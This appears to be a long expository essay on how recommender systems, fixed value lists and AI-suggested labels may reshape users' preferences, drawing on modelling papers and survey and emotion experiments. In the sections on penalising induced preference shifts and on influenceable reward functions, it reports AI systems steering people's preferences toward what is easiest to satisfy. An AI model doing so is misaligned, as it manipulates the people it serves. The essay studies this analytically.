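Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a person's preferences as a list of numbers, *p*, with one number for each quality an item could have. A film, for example, has its own list, *v*, with a number for each genre. To find out how much the person likes the film, you multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives *p*·*v*. After each recommendation, her preferences change as follows:

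new *p* = *p* + η(*p*·*v*)*v*, rescaled to length one

Here η is the size of the step, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. She moves towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes, for which *p*·*v* is negative.

Here is an invented example, which is not in their paper. Suppose an app's list has a category for caring but none for solitude, and the journal writer who turned down a promotion cares equally about both. Her preferences start at (0.71, 0.71), with caring first. Every prompt is about caring, so *v* is (1, 0), and η is 0.1. The first prompt raises caring by a tenth, which gives (0.78, 0.71), and rescaling turns this into (0.74, 0.67). Each further prompt shrinks solitude relative to caring by the same factor, 1.1. Solitude falls to 0.36 after 10 prompts and 0.09 after 25. (Dean and Morgenstern's stated formula for this case has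 a misprinted exponent, but their proof gives these figures.)

Now suppose her original preferences still influence her. After each prompt, we mix 90% of her updated preferences with 10% of her original ones and rescale again. Her interest in solitude is 0.50 after 10 prompts and then settles near 0.44, so she keeps more than half of it however long the prompts continue. If we mix in only 1% of her original preferences, her interest in solitude settles near 0.07.

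The app behaves identically in all these cases. Only an assumption about the writer differs, and nobody has measured the true figure for journal writers. The step size is also invented, so 25 prompts could represent a month or a decade.

Only rescaling lowers the value the writer places on solitude. Without it, solitude would stay at 0.71 while caring grew to 7.7 after 25 prompts. With rescaling, preferences share a fixed total, so one can grow only if another shrinks. This is reasonable for how she spends her Sundays but less so for what she loves, since a person can become more devoted to her family and still enjoy being alone as much as ever.

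If the rule is right, a recommender can do well while learning very little about its users. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeatedly showing someone an item she likes at least slightly brings her close to liking it perfectly. If each person always gets the item closest to their preferences, people who started with different preferences converge on the same few items, which the paper calls mode collapse. With ten kinds of prompt, for example, an app's thousand users would end up with at most ten different sets of preferences.

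They also look for recommendations that leave people's preferences roughly unchanged. They choose items at random, with probabilities set so that the items' pulls on a person's preferences cancel out. This works if people become less sensitive over time and if the available items lie in enough different directions from a person's initial preferences. An app whose prompts are all about caring cannot do this for our writer, however it mixes them, because no prompt pulls toward the interests they leave out.

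### Rival rules for how people change

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that many models of this kind have little basis in psychology. They say that a model in which people end up almost always consuming one type of content is unlikely to match observations. That criticism applies to the first version of the example above, which leaves out the pull of old preferences.

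Some mathematical models of recommendation use three findings from psychology as rules for how preferences change. Under mere exposure, people come to like whatever they see often, so their preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards each item they are shown, even one they dislike. Under operant conditioning, preferences move towards content that is better than people expected and away from content that is worse. Under hedonic adaptation, enjoyment returns to a personal baseline whatever the recommender does.

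| Rule, with prompts about caring only | Solitude after 10 prompts | After 25 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Morgenstern's update | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| The same update without rescaling | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same update with 10% of the original preferences mixed in | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mere exposure, moving 10% of the way each time | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

Different rules can move a preference in opposite directions. If a writer dislikes prompts about achievement, each new one makes her dislike them more under Dean and Morgenstern's update, whereas under mere exposure she gradually comes to like them.

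Psychological experiments offer some support for each rule, but their settings were very different from a journaling app. In one that Curmei and colleagues describe, each extra look at a picture of an invented product raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was only 0.03 when the picture drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. By contrast, people's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 over three days. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their rules would fit data from real recommenders.

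The assumption that old preferences continue to influence people has better support than the 10% figure. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) points to extensive empirical support for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people stay attached to their initial views while others influence them. That model concerns opinions in social groups, so it makes some lasting attachment plausible here but doesn't establish how strong it would be.

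### A changed person or a partial record

Suppose two women start at (0.71, 0.71) and the app asks each of them about her family 25 times. The first changes as Dean and Morgenstern's update predicts, and her interest in solitude falls to 0.09. The second does not change. She still goes walking alone every Saturday, but she answers the app's questions out of politeness. Both logs contain only 25 "caring" labels.

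| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the log | 25 caring | 25 caring |
| Profile on the screen | 100% caring | 100% caring |
| Interest in solitude at the start | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Interest in solitude at the end | 0.09 | 0.71 |

Analysing the log further would not help, but one invitation to spend a weekend alone probably would. The same problem arises if the women write about whatever they like and the software always assigns the nearest label.

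An app that recorded how warmly each woman responded would do better, because in the model the first woman's liking for caring prompts rises from 0.71 to almost 1, while the second woman's stays at 0.71. But someone who starts at (0.71, −0.71), and so hates being alone as much as our writer enjoys it, would rate every caring prompt the same as our writer does, so even perfect ratings of those prompts could not distinguish the two. Dean and Morgenstern show that, in principle, ratings can reveal a person's original preferences, at least among nearby possibilities, if the items she sees cover every dimension between them. A fixed list that omits a dimension does not meet that condition, so collecting more data through the same list would not solve the problem.

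### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Feedback loops in recommenders are one case of a more general problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, mention traffic services that report a clear road and so draw enough drivers to fill it.

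They trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts would always undermine themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still be right after everyone has heard it.

Perdomo and colleagues apply a similar idea to machine learning. A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best available for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. They illustrate this with a biased coin, which we can adapt to a journaling app with invented numbers. Suppose 60% of someone's entries would be about family if the app's forecast were a neutral 50%. For every 10 percentage points the forecast is above 50%, the app asks enough extra questions about family to raise the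 true share by 2 points. A forecast of 60% therefore leads to a true share of 62%. The company retrains the app, which now forecasts 62%, and the share rises to 62.4%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the true share both settle at 62.5%.

The app is now accurate, and nothing in the company's data shows that the app caused part of the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can tell apart from the real outcomes. So an accurate profile is poor evidence that the app didn't influence its user.

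Learning what people do also differs from steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In the same example, an app that minimised its average squared error after release would forecast 66.7%, which would push the true share to 63.3%. The forecast would be slightly wrong, but the writer would be more predictable, so the app's error would fall from 0.2344 to 0.2333. Although the gain is tiny here, it arises without anyone at the company intending to influence her.

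Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if people respond weakly enough to changes in the predictor and the measure of error meets certain conditions. They also give cases where retraining fails to settle without these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a large class of algorithms that learn continuously, those whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. A stable point can still have high error, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable points arrive at the worst possible error.

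The basic framework has no memory, since the same predictor always produces the same behaviour. If our imaginary company replaced its forecast with a neutral one, the share of family entries would immediately return to 60%. The writer may have written more about her family only because she was answering more questions about them. A feedback loop can therefore be complete and stable without any lasting change in what she wants.

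### Penalties, limits and refusals

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to check a recommender for unwanted influence before releasing it. They first train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. The model infers preferences from those choices, using an assumed formula for how people choose, and learns how the preferences tend to change. They can then use the model to simulate users, run the new recommender on them, and compare the resulting preference shifts with shifts they regard as safe.

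They try two such "safe" paths. In one, preferences stay where they started. In the other, they drift as they would if the recommendations were random. The penalised recommender earns points for items that people like at the time, and also for items they would have liked on each of the safe paths. These were the average scores with simulated users:

| Recommender | Liking at the time | Judged by original preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
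|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for immediate liking | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Aims for long-term liking | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Aims for long-term liking, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender pleased people most by shifting their preferences toward those that were easiest to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, its choices would have had almost no value. The penalties largely prevented this shift, but people liked the recommendations about 30% less at the time.

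The researchers deliberately built a simulated world in which changing people's preferences would benefit a recommender, so these results show that the method can work, but not how often real recommenders need it. The learned model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the total for the unpenalised long-term recommender, the one it was meant to catch, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. A journaling app would face a further difficulty, because choices among listed prompts reveal little about interests that are not on the list.

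Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest explicit limits on influence as one of several constraints on AI systems. They measure the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under some reference policy. The gap at each step cannot exceed a cap, and the gaps across all steps cannot add up to more than a total budget. With "no change" as the reference and a cap of 0.2, the app in the solitude example could ask four caring questions in a row but not a fifth.

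Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap at any one time. Under the cap, a system could reach the maximum gap in a single step and stay there. The budget adds up the gap at each step, so a small shift that lasts can use more of it than a large one that fades. A gap of 0.05 over 100 steps uses 5 units, while a gap of 0.5 over five steps uses 2.5. This may be appropriate if lasting change is the main concern. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the size of either limit and report no data.

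Users can also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less often once they notice that their opinions have drifted. Each person has an innate opinion that keeps pulling her back. Suppose her opinion after reading a recommended item is 40% her innate opinion, 20% her previous opinion and 40% the recommendation. If she reads everything and nobody else influences her, she ends up halfway between her innate opinion and the recommended one. If she skips half the items at random, she ends up 27% of the way there on average. If she keeps cutting back whenever she has drifted too far, she returns to her innate opinion, but in the long run she stops reading recommended items altogether.

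Her friends complicate this, because they may keep reading and pass the influence on. The assumption that she knows what her innate opinion was is more doubtful. A user of a journaling app may have no record of her earlier self except the one the app made. If the app never had a category for solitude, its charts won't show that she used to like it.

### Preferences that do not exist yet

The models described so far assume that people have complete preferences from the start. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out that people often have no preference to express. Someone buying her first hiking boots cannot say how deep she wants the tread until she learns why it matters. In their model, people can state a preference about some features when asked, but they need examples for others and an explanation for technical ones.

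They tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. They then built a benchmark with simulated shoppers, in which an AI agent has to find the item a shopper would want and teach her enough to recognise it. None of the five language models scored above 56%. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences in advance, but only 27.6% after five turns of conversation. Newer models may do better.

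If people need help to form preferences, an app that avoids all influence could also be useless to them. But the sweater study counted any stated preference as a success, and it could not distinguish a participant who had discovered what she liked from one who had picked up an idea from the examples. The benchmark avoids this problem by assigning each simulated shopper a correct item in advance, but nobody has such an answer for what a journal writer should value.

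### Influence compared with what?

One objection to this line of work is that nobody can call an influence harmful without saying what the person should have been like instead. Her preferences would have changed anyway, and her earlier ones also had causes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models AI systems that can change the preferences they are meant to satisfy. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI system shows him some, he will become a believer and want more. The first exposure scores −100 by his current preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes the total score, using Bob's preferences at each step, will make him a believer if it has more than two steps. A system that always uses his initial preferences will not show him conspiracy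 theories, which seems right. But if Bob is already a believer when he starts using the system, the same rule will lead it to keep him one.

The mathematics cannot determine whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should count. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves, the numbers would be the same, but most people would welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what the system should aim for, and find that each one either permits questionable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

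| Baseline | Where it appears | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person's original preferences | Dean and Morgenstern; one of two in the 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues | Counts growth as damage and can preserve a bad starting point |
| Drift under random recommendations | The other baseline in the 2022 method | Depends on what is available to recommend |
| An innate opinion | Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | A person may not have one, or may not know it |
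| A reference that depends on context, such as no intervention or a human tutor | Kanwal and Tran | Someone has to choose it, and no intervention can leave existing harm in place |
| The person's own later judgement | Kanwal and Tran, as a separate constraint | The system may have shaped the judgement |

Random recommendations are a particularly poor baseline for a fixed list. In the solitude example, every prompt the app can offer is about caring, so choosing among them at random produces the same drift. A penalty based on this baseline would be zero even as the writer's interest in solitude fell to 0.09. Carroll and colleagues wanted random recommendations to stand in for an ideal person with access to all content, but they can't do so when the list leaves some content out. The baseline would need to include prompts from outside the list, or days with no prompt.

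A randomly chosen comparison group is enough to measure influence. The objection is right about harm, though, because calling a change bad requires a view about what is good for the people involved. That judgement is fairly safe when several baselines agree, as they would if users came to want something they had rejected before and regretted afterwards. It is much less safe if someone becomes more devoted to her family, spends less time alone and says she is glad.

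### Tests against human behaviour

Experiments with people test parts of these models rather than the whole loop. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which a system told people, before each music excerpt, that they would like or dislike it. The two messages were equally common. People's ratings shifted with the message, and a forecast of dislike lowered ratings more when they trusted the system. The system's accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. This supports the idea that a forecast about someone's taste can change their response, but people rated the music straight after hearing it, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting preferences.

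*SimUSER* (2025) tested repeated exposure on 50 simulated users, played by language models, who were shown only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different ones lower. The models may have reproduced a pattern described in their training data, so the result is closer to another simulation than to evidence about human beings.

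Real people may choose differently even when their tastes haven't changed. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes an experiment on the film website MovieLens that varied recommendations at random and asked people how good they expected films to be before they watched them. According to *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), the recommendations changed those expectations, and the expectations predicted what people watched. A person who learns that a film is probably good may watch it even though she still likes the same kinds of film. Similarly, a prompt about family could remind our writer to phone her mother without making her value family more.

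None of these studies estimates how strongly a journal writer's original preferences would pull her back. Stopping the prompts for a while would give some indication. Under Dean and Morgenstern's update, an interest in solitude that had fallen to 0.09 would stay there. With the 10% pull from her original preferences, an interest that had fallen to 0.44 would climb back to about 0.62 within ten steps.

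## Experiments on fixed lists and what people notice

Survey researchers were comparing lists of answers with people's own words long before journaling apps existed. They usually split a sample at random and ask both halves the same question, one half with a list of answers (a closed question) and the other without (an open question). Because the split is random, any large difference between the halves almost certainly comes from the list. Researchers ran many experiments on question wording in the 1940s and then mostly stopped. The American sociologists Schuman and Presser (1977) took the work up again.

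### Answers that appear and disappear

One of their questions was what people would most prefer in a job. The closed version offered five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours with lots of free time, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. According to Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys*, part of an online textbook on social research, nearly 60% of the answers to the open version were not among those five. Our journal writer would probably have picked short hours to protect her Sunday dinners, and readers of the results would have thought she wanted more leisure.

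In 1987 Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tried a deliberately bad list. They asked some Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and gave others four problems that people rarely mention. The closed version also invited people to name a different problem if they preferred. Only 2.4% of those with the open question named any of the four, but 60% of those with the list chose one. These are some of the gaps from that study and from an earlier one by Schuman and Presser:

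| Question | Answer | Volunteered it | Chose it from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | Quality of public schools | 1% | 32% |
| Most important national problem | Pollution | 1% | 14% |
| Most important event or change of the past 50 years | Invention of the computer | 1% | 30% |
| Most important thing for children to learn | To think for themselves | 5% | 62% |

Fixed lists can also keep people from giving answers that aren't on them. Early in 1977, when Schuman and Presser were asking people about the country's most important problem, a bitter winter left parts of the United States short of natural gas. About a fifth of people who were asked the open question volunteered energy shortages. Almost nobody who was asked the closed question did, because the researchers' list didn't include them.

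Adding an "other" option to a fixed list rarely helps. Krosnick and Presser (2009) explain in *Question and Questionnaire Design* that people tend to choose from the listed answers even when they are free to give another. Software may use an "other" category for sentences that fit no other label, but people who sort their own answers seldom do. If a list leaves out an answer many people would have given, even the ranking of the other answers can change, so the top value on an app's chart could depend on what the designers omitted.

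Boredom may be part of the reason. Krosnick and Presser describe how tired or uninterested people settle for the first answer that seems acceptable. Someone writing about her own mother presumably tries harder than someone answering a stranger's questions about the state of the nation, so a list might influence her less. These surveys also recorded a single answer, and the researchers did not check later whether people who had chosen "pollution" were still worried about it.

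Effortmark's *Book review* of Schuman and Presser's later book on survey questions quotes them as finding no strong support for the view that open questions are better, and as warning that the wording of an open question can also constrain answers. For example, an app that asks "What are you grateful for?" has no list of categories, but users will not write much about grudges in response.

### Reminding, hinting and changing minds

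A list might remind people of things they already care about, show them what kind of answer the researcher wants, or change what they think. Any of these would produce the gaps in the table, but only the third would mean that a journaling app had changed its user's views.

The simplest explanation is that lists remind people of things. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, point out that recognising something on a list is easier than recalling it unaided. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, people mentioned security as an important feature of a job 13 percent less often when they had no list. Someone who has never been out of work may not think of security unprompted, and still be right to tick it. But what people think of without help is also informative. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found that, on balance, open answers reflect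 people's important concerns.

Schwarz and Hippler put more weight on hints. They argue that people treat a survey as a conversation and assume that whatever the researcher includes is relevant. Without a list, people leave out things that seem too obvious to mention, or that may not count as an answer. For example, far fewer people named crime as the country's most important problem in the open version of the question than in a closed version that listed it. Krosnick and Presser think this is because people regard crime as a local problem until they see it on a list of national problems. They could be equally afraid of crime in both cases. Similarly, our writer may never mention in her journal that she loves her mother, because it seems too obvious to write down.

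Even the numbers on a scale can affect how people interpret its labels. Schwarz and colleagues asked a representative sample of German adults how successful they had been in life, from "not at all" to "extremely". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% put themselves in the lower half, from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent points, from −5 to 0. Further experiments showed that people read "not at all successful" as a lack of success when it was next to a 0, but as failure when it was next to a −5. The gap therefore reflects how people read the scale more than how they saw their lives. This question is closer to journaling than one about national problems.

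Some evidence suggests that a list can also change how people judge themselves. In another German study, 132 people reported how much television they watched each day. Some had a low scale, which ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2½ hours", while others had a high scale, which started at "up to 2½ hours". The share reporting more than 2½ hours was 16% on the low scale and 38% on the high one. People seemed to assume that the middle of the scale was typical, and those with the low scale tended to find themselves near the top. They then rated television as more important in their leisure time than the other group did. In a second experiment, people with the low scale were less satisfied with the variety of things they did in their free time.

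This is a small change in self-image, and it also affected answers to a question that had no such scale. But people answered that question in the same session, and the list contained amounts of time rather than kinds of value. The effect of the scale on reported viewing also disappeared when people could look through a programme guide first. Rereading old entries might protect a journal writer in the same way, if she reads the entries and not just the app's summary.

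Another experiment by Schwarz and colleagues shows how to separate the effect of reminding people of something from other effects. Before rating how typically German various drinks were, some people estimated how many Germans drink vodka and others how many drink beer. Those asked about vodka rated the other drinks as more typically German than those asked about beer did. The difference disappeared when people instead estimated the calories in vodka or beer, although that question must have brought the drinks to mind just as well. So merely thinking of vodka wasn't enough to change the ratings. The question about Germans changed them by giving people something to compare the other drinks with.

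Researchers could separate the explanations for value lists with a series of designs like these:

| Design | What it could show |
|---|---|
| An open question against a closed one | That the list matters, but not why |
| An open question that explains what counts, without naming any answers | Whether people were holding back answers they thought irrelevant |
| Everyone reads the list, but half then answer in their own words | Whether a reminder is enough to produce the effect |
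| A follow-up question about what people meant by the answer they chose | Whether they read the category as the designers did |
| A different question afterwards, without the list or its vocabulary | Whether people's judgement of themselves has changed |
| The same different question some weeks later | Whether the change lasts |

*Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) builds on Schuman's older proposal that interviewers ask people to explain their answers to a random selection of closed questions. An app could easily do this too. If it labelled an entry "security" and the writer agreed, it could sometimes ask her what security meant to her in that entry.

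None of these designs would show which answer is right. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) notes that a factual question, unlike a question about opinions, has a true answer for each person. A researcher can in principle check how much television people watch, but has no similar way to check whether they value their family more than their independence.

### Naming a feeling

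Experiments on emotion words are closer to journaling, because people apply the words to their own feelings. Typically, participants look at unpleasant photographs, put what they feel into words (affect labelling) and rate how bad they feel. Lieberman, Inagaki and colleagues (2011), in *Subjective responses to emotional stimuli during labeling, reappraisal, and distraction*, found that people reported less distress while labelling than while just looking. Labelling reduced distress about as much as distraction or reappraisal (reinterpreting a situation so that it is less upsetting). Yet participants did not expect labelling to help, and experiencing the benefit didn't change their minds. If people misjudge the effect of such a simple label, a user saying that an app's labels don't affect her is weak evidence that they don't.

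The benefit of labelling feelings seems to depend on how upsetting the picture is. In *Affect labeling*, Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory (2022) had 79 people choose between two labels for their feelings about each picture. Choosing a label reduced distress at very disturbing pictures but increased it at mildly unpleasant ones. A separate experiment with 63 people used only very disturbing pictures and found no difference between choosing the label at once and choosing it ten seconds later. A journal entry about a tedious meeting is more like the mild pictures, so labelling it might make the writer feel slightly worse.

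Naming an emotion can also make it harder to change. In *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies* (Nook, Satpute and Ochsner, 2021), 80 young adults rated a set of pictures, then saw them again with different instructions. Inventing a less upsetting story for each picture reduced unpleasant feelings by 1.66 points on a seven-point scale, but the reduction was only 0.63 points when people first said aloud which emotion they felt. Naming alone had no detectable effect on unpleasant feelings.

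That comparison was slightly unfair because the people who named their emotions had to fit two tasks into the same 12 seconds. In a second study, with 60 people, Nook and colleagues gave each task its own six seconds. The gap shrank to about a quarter of a point, and it was similar for people who tried to accept the feeling and let it pass. The researchers suggest that naming a vague feeling may "crystallize" it and make the first interpretation harder to revise, though they allow that naming may simply be tiring. If the first explanation is right, it matters for apps that label a thinking trap just before asking the user to rethink the thought.

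Ariely, Mokady and colleagues (2026), in *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*, repeated the first experiment twice online, with 111 and 115 people who typed the emotion instead of saying it. They also asked everyone to rate the pictures again one to two days later.

| Change in unpleasant feelings | Reinterpreting only | Naming, then reinterpreting |
|---|---|---|
| Nook and colleagues, first study | −1.66 | −0.63 |
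| Ariely and colleagues, first study | −1.32 | −0.10 |
| Ariely and colleagues, second study | −0.68 | +0.07 |

The immediate result held up well in both. By the follow-up, however, Ariely and colleagues detected no effect of either naming or reinterpreting. They note that the follow-up used the same instructions as the first viewing, which may have encouraged people to react as they had then. Still, an effect that disappears within two days would matter to a journal writer mainly in the minutes after she sees a label.

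The effects of labelling on the brain may last longer and change direction. *Current and lasting effects of affect labeling on late positive potential (LPP)* (2023) reports an experiment that measured the brain's electrical responses to negative pictures. The responses were larger while people were labelling the pictures and smaller when they saw the same pictures again, and the difference from pictures they had only viewed lasted long after the task. However, a weaker brain response to a picture is very different from a new belief about oneself.

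### Words from a list and words of one's own

In the two experiments by Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory, people chose from words the researchers supplied, whereas Nook and colleagues let people think of their own. Fujii and Nakagawa (2025) draw the same distinction in *Putting feelings into words*. Nook and colleagues think this difference may help explain why labelling lowers distress in some studies but not in theirs, since picking a word probably takes less thought than finding one. That is plausible, but the studies also used different pictures and procedures.

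An earlier experiment by Fitzpatrick and colleagues might have helped, because it combined labelling with later attempts to manage a feeling, but later papers contradict each other about its results. Nook and colleagues report that labelling helped healthy participants and not those with borderline personality disorder, while Ariely and colleagues report the reverse. A better test would show everyone the same pictures and randomly assign them to choose a word, think of their own or do neither.

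People seem ready to accept a supplied word. In Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory's experiments, participants had only two labels to choose from each time, yet they rated the accuracy of the ones they chose at 4.7 out of 5 on average. The researchers had presumably picked sensible words for each picture. Even so, a user who agrees that "anxious" describes her entry may only mean that it fits better than the alternative.

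*Use Your (Own) Words* (Seah and Coifman, 2021), the study most like a journaling app, showed people a set of emotion labels and then tracked how they described their feelings in daily life for 14 days. People who had seen the labels used more specific emotion language and reported less negative feeling. So a list can expand someone's vocabulary even after she stops looking at it. The study was a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than a full paper. More specific words are also not necessarily more accurate. Someone who has just learned "resentful" may start using it for feelings she would once have called tiredness.

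Studies of this kind need a comparison group, because keeping a record may by itself change how people talk about their feelings. Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley (2021), in *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment*, found that people made finer distinctions between emotions as they repeatedly reported them in everyday life. If users' vocabulary grew over a month, an app's developers could easily attribute the growth to its categories even if record-keeping had caused it.

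Researchers can measure such changes without a list. In *Using Freely Generated Labels Instead of Rating Scales to Assess Emotion*, participants described their current emotion in one or more words of their own. The positivity of these words matched how good participants said they felt and was associated with their mental health. Researchers testing a journaling app could use the same method to learn how users describe themselves when they can't see the app's categories.

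### Tags that users invent

Some websites let people file links or photographs under tags, which are keywords they make up themselves. There is no fixed list, but people can usually see which tags others have used. In *Semantic Imitation in Social Tagging* (2010), Wai-Tat Fu and colleagues compared people who could see other people's tags with people who could not. Those who could see them created tags closer in meaning to the existing ones. Fu and colleagues argue that existing tags affect how people interpret a page, which then guides the tags they choose. People might also follow existing tags because they think they are supposed to, so this result alone does not show that the tags changed how anyone saw the subject.

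In *The Collective Knowledge of Social Tags* (2013), Ulrike Cress, Christoph Held and Joachim Kimmerle gave people tag clouds, which show how strongly a community associates various words with a topic. They designed the clouds to conflict with the associations people already had. Both sets of associations influenced which links people followed, and browsing moved people's own associations towards the cloud's.

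This is better evidence of a change in thinking than most of the survey experiments provide, because the researchers measured people's associations as well as their word choices. But the participants were looking for information about a topic, and other people's tags are often a sensible guide to what is worth knowing. Our writer has much better evidence about her own Sundays than any community does. We also can't tell from the experiments whether the new associations would have lasted for months in ordinary life.

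Letting people add categories can reveal what the designers of a fixed list missed. *Wiki surveys* describes an online survey in which New Yorkers chose between pairs of ideas for making the city greener. The Mayor's Office started with 25 ideas and let people submit more, subject to its approval. Over about four months, 1,436 people submitted 464 new ideas, and eight of the ten most popular ideas at the end came from participants. A closed survey would have missed most of these top ideas. However, because the submissions greatly outnumbered the original 25, the result doesn't show that a typical new idea was better than a typical official one.

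A private journal has no other users to supply tags, so new ones would have to come from the writer. If the app showed her the tags she invented in January, she might start fitting her June entries to them. The tags would still influence how she sorts her life, but they would be in her own words, and she could add a new one, such as "owing my mother", whenever she liked.

### When a language model suggests the label

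*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how seeing an AI model's label first affects the labels people choose. The study recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from conversations in New York and Boston. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about Covid and vaccines, using 20 categories such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "getting back to normal". Everyone had the same fixed list and could leave an excerpt unlabelled. Only some people also saw suggestions from GPT-4, so the experiment isolated the effect of the suggestions from that of the list.

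Seeing the suggestions strongly affected which labels workers chose. Without them, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. With them, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. This range includes a version that told workers the suggestions came from AI. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, produced a smaller rise, to 65%.

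The shift also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Workers without suggestions found people "basing decisions on data" in only four of the 200 excerpts, the fewest for any personal motive for vaccination. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text on the screen found it in 19, which tied it for second place. A researcher could easily conclude from the labels made with suggestions that New Yorkers had weighed the evidence, when the labels made without them would suggest that they mostly had not.

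Schroeder and colleagues then measured GPT-4's accuracy against each set of human labels. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. A company that reports how often users accept its app's labels may therefore be measuring the labels' influence on users as much as their quality.

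The workers did not seem careless. With suggestions, they took no less time and did about as well on questions that checked whether they understood the task. They also reported understanding the task and the community better. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped them notice labels they had overlooked, which is easy to do with 20 categories, or the workers may have assumed that the suggestions were what the researchers wanted. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and nobody asked the workers later whether their view of New Yorkers had changed.

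They were also labelling strangers' words in a paid task that took about 35 minutes. Schroeder and colleagues expect that people with expert knowledge or a personal connection to the material might resist suggestions more. A journal writer knows what she meant, and may reject the label "achievement" at once if the job sounded dull. She may be easier to sway when she has no settled view, such as on whether she stayed out of love or duty. An app could test this by asking some users, chosen at random, to label an entry before they see its suggestion. A month later, it could ask all users about the same entry and have them answer in their own words.

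## Experiments that tell people how they rank their values

Milton Rokeach, who devised the list of 36 values, also used it to try to change what people valued. He asked students to rank the values, told them what the result meant, and tested them again weeks or months later. His experiments are among the closest early parallels to an app that shows people a profile of themselves. The main difference is that his students ranked the values themselves, while an app infers a ranking from what people write.

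### Rokeach's procedure

Rokeach called the method value self-confrontation. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, a doctoral dissertation written under Rokeach's guidance, describes the version he used at Michigan State University. It takes a single session:

1. A student ranks the 18 "terminal" values on Rokeach's list, such as freedom and equality, by their importance to her.
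2. She guesses how students at the university rank them on average.
3. She sees the real averages from 298 students, with freedom first and equality eleventh.
4. The experimenter says this suggests that students care much more about their own freedom than about other people's. She compares her ranking with the average.
5. She reports whether she sympathises with the civil rights movement and whether she has taken part in it.
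6. She sees a second table. All groups rank freedom highly, but civil rights activists put equality even higher, while opponents put it far down.
7. The experimenter suggests that the opponents may want freedom only for themselves. She compares her own ranking again.
8. She answers questions about the session and marks which of her rankings she is now dissatisfied with.

Rokeach assumed that most students thought of themselves as fair-minded. A student who has just ranked equality twelfth may feel that her ranking doesn't fit this view of herself. In his theory, the resulting dissatisfaction with herself leads her to rank equality higher.

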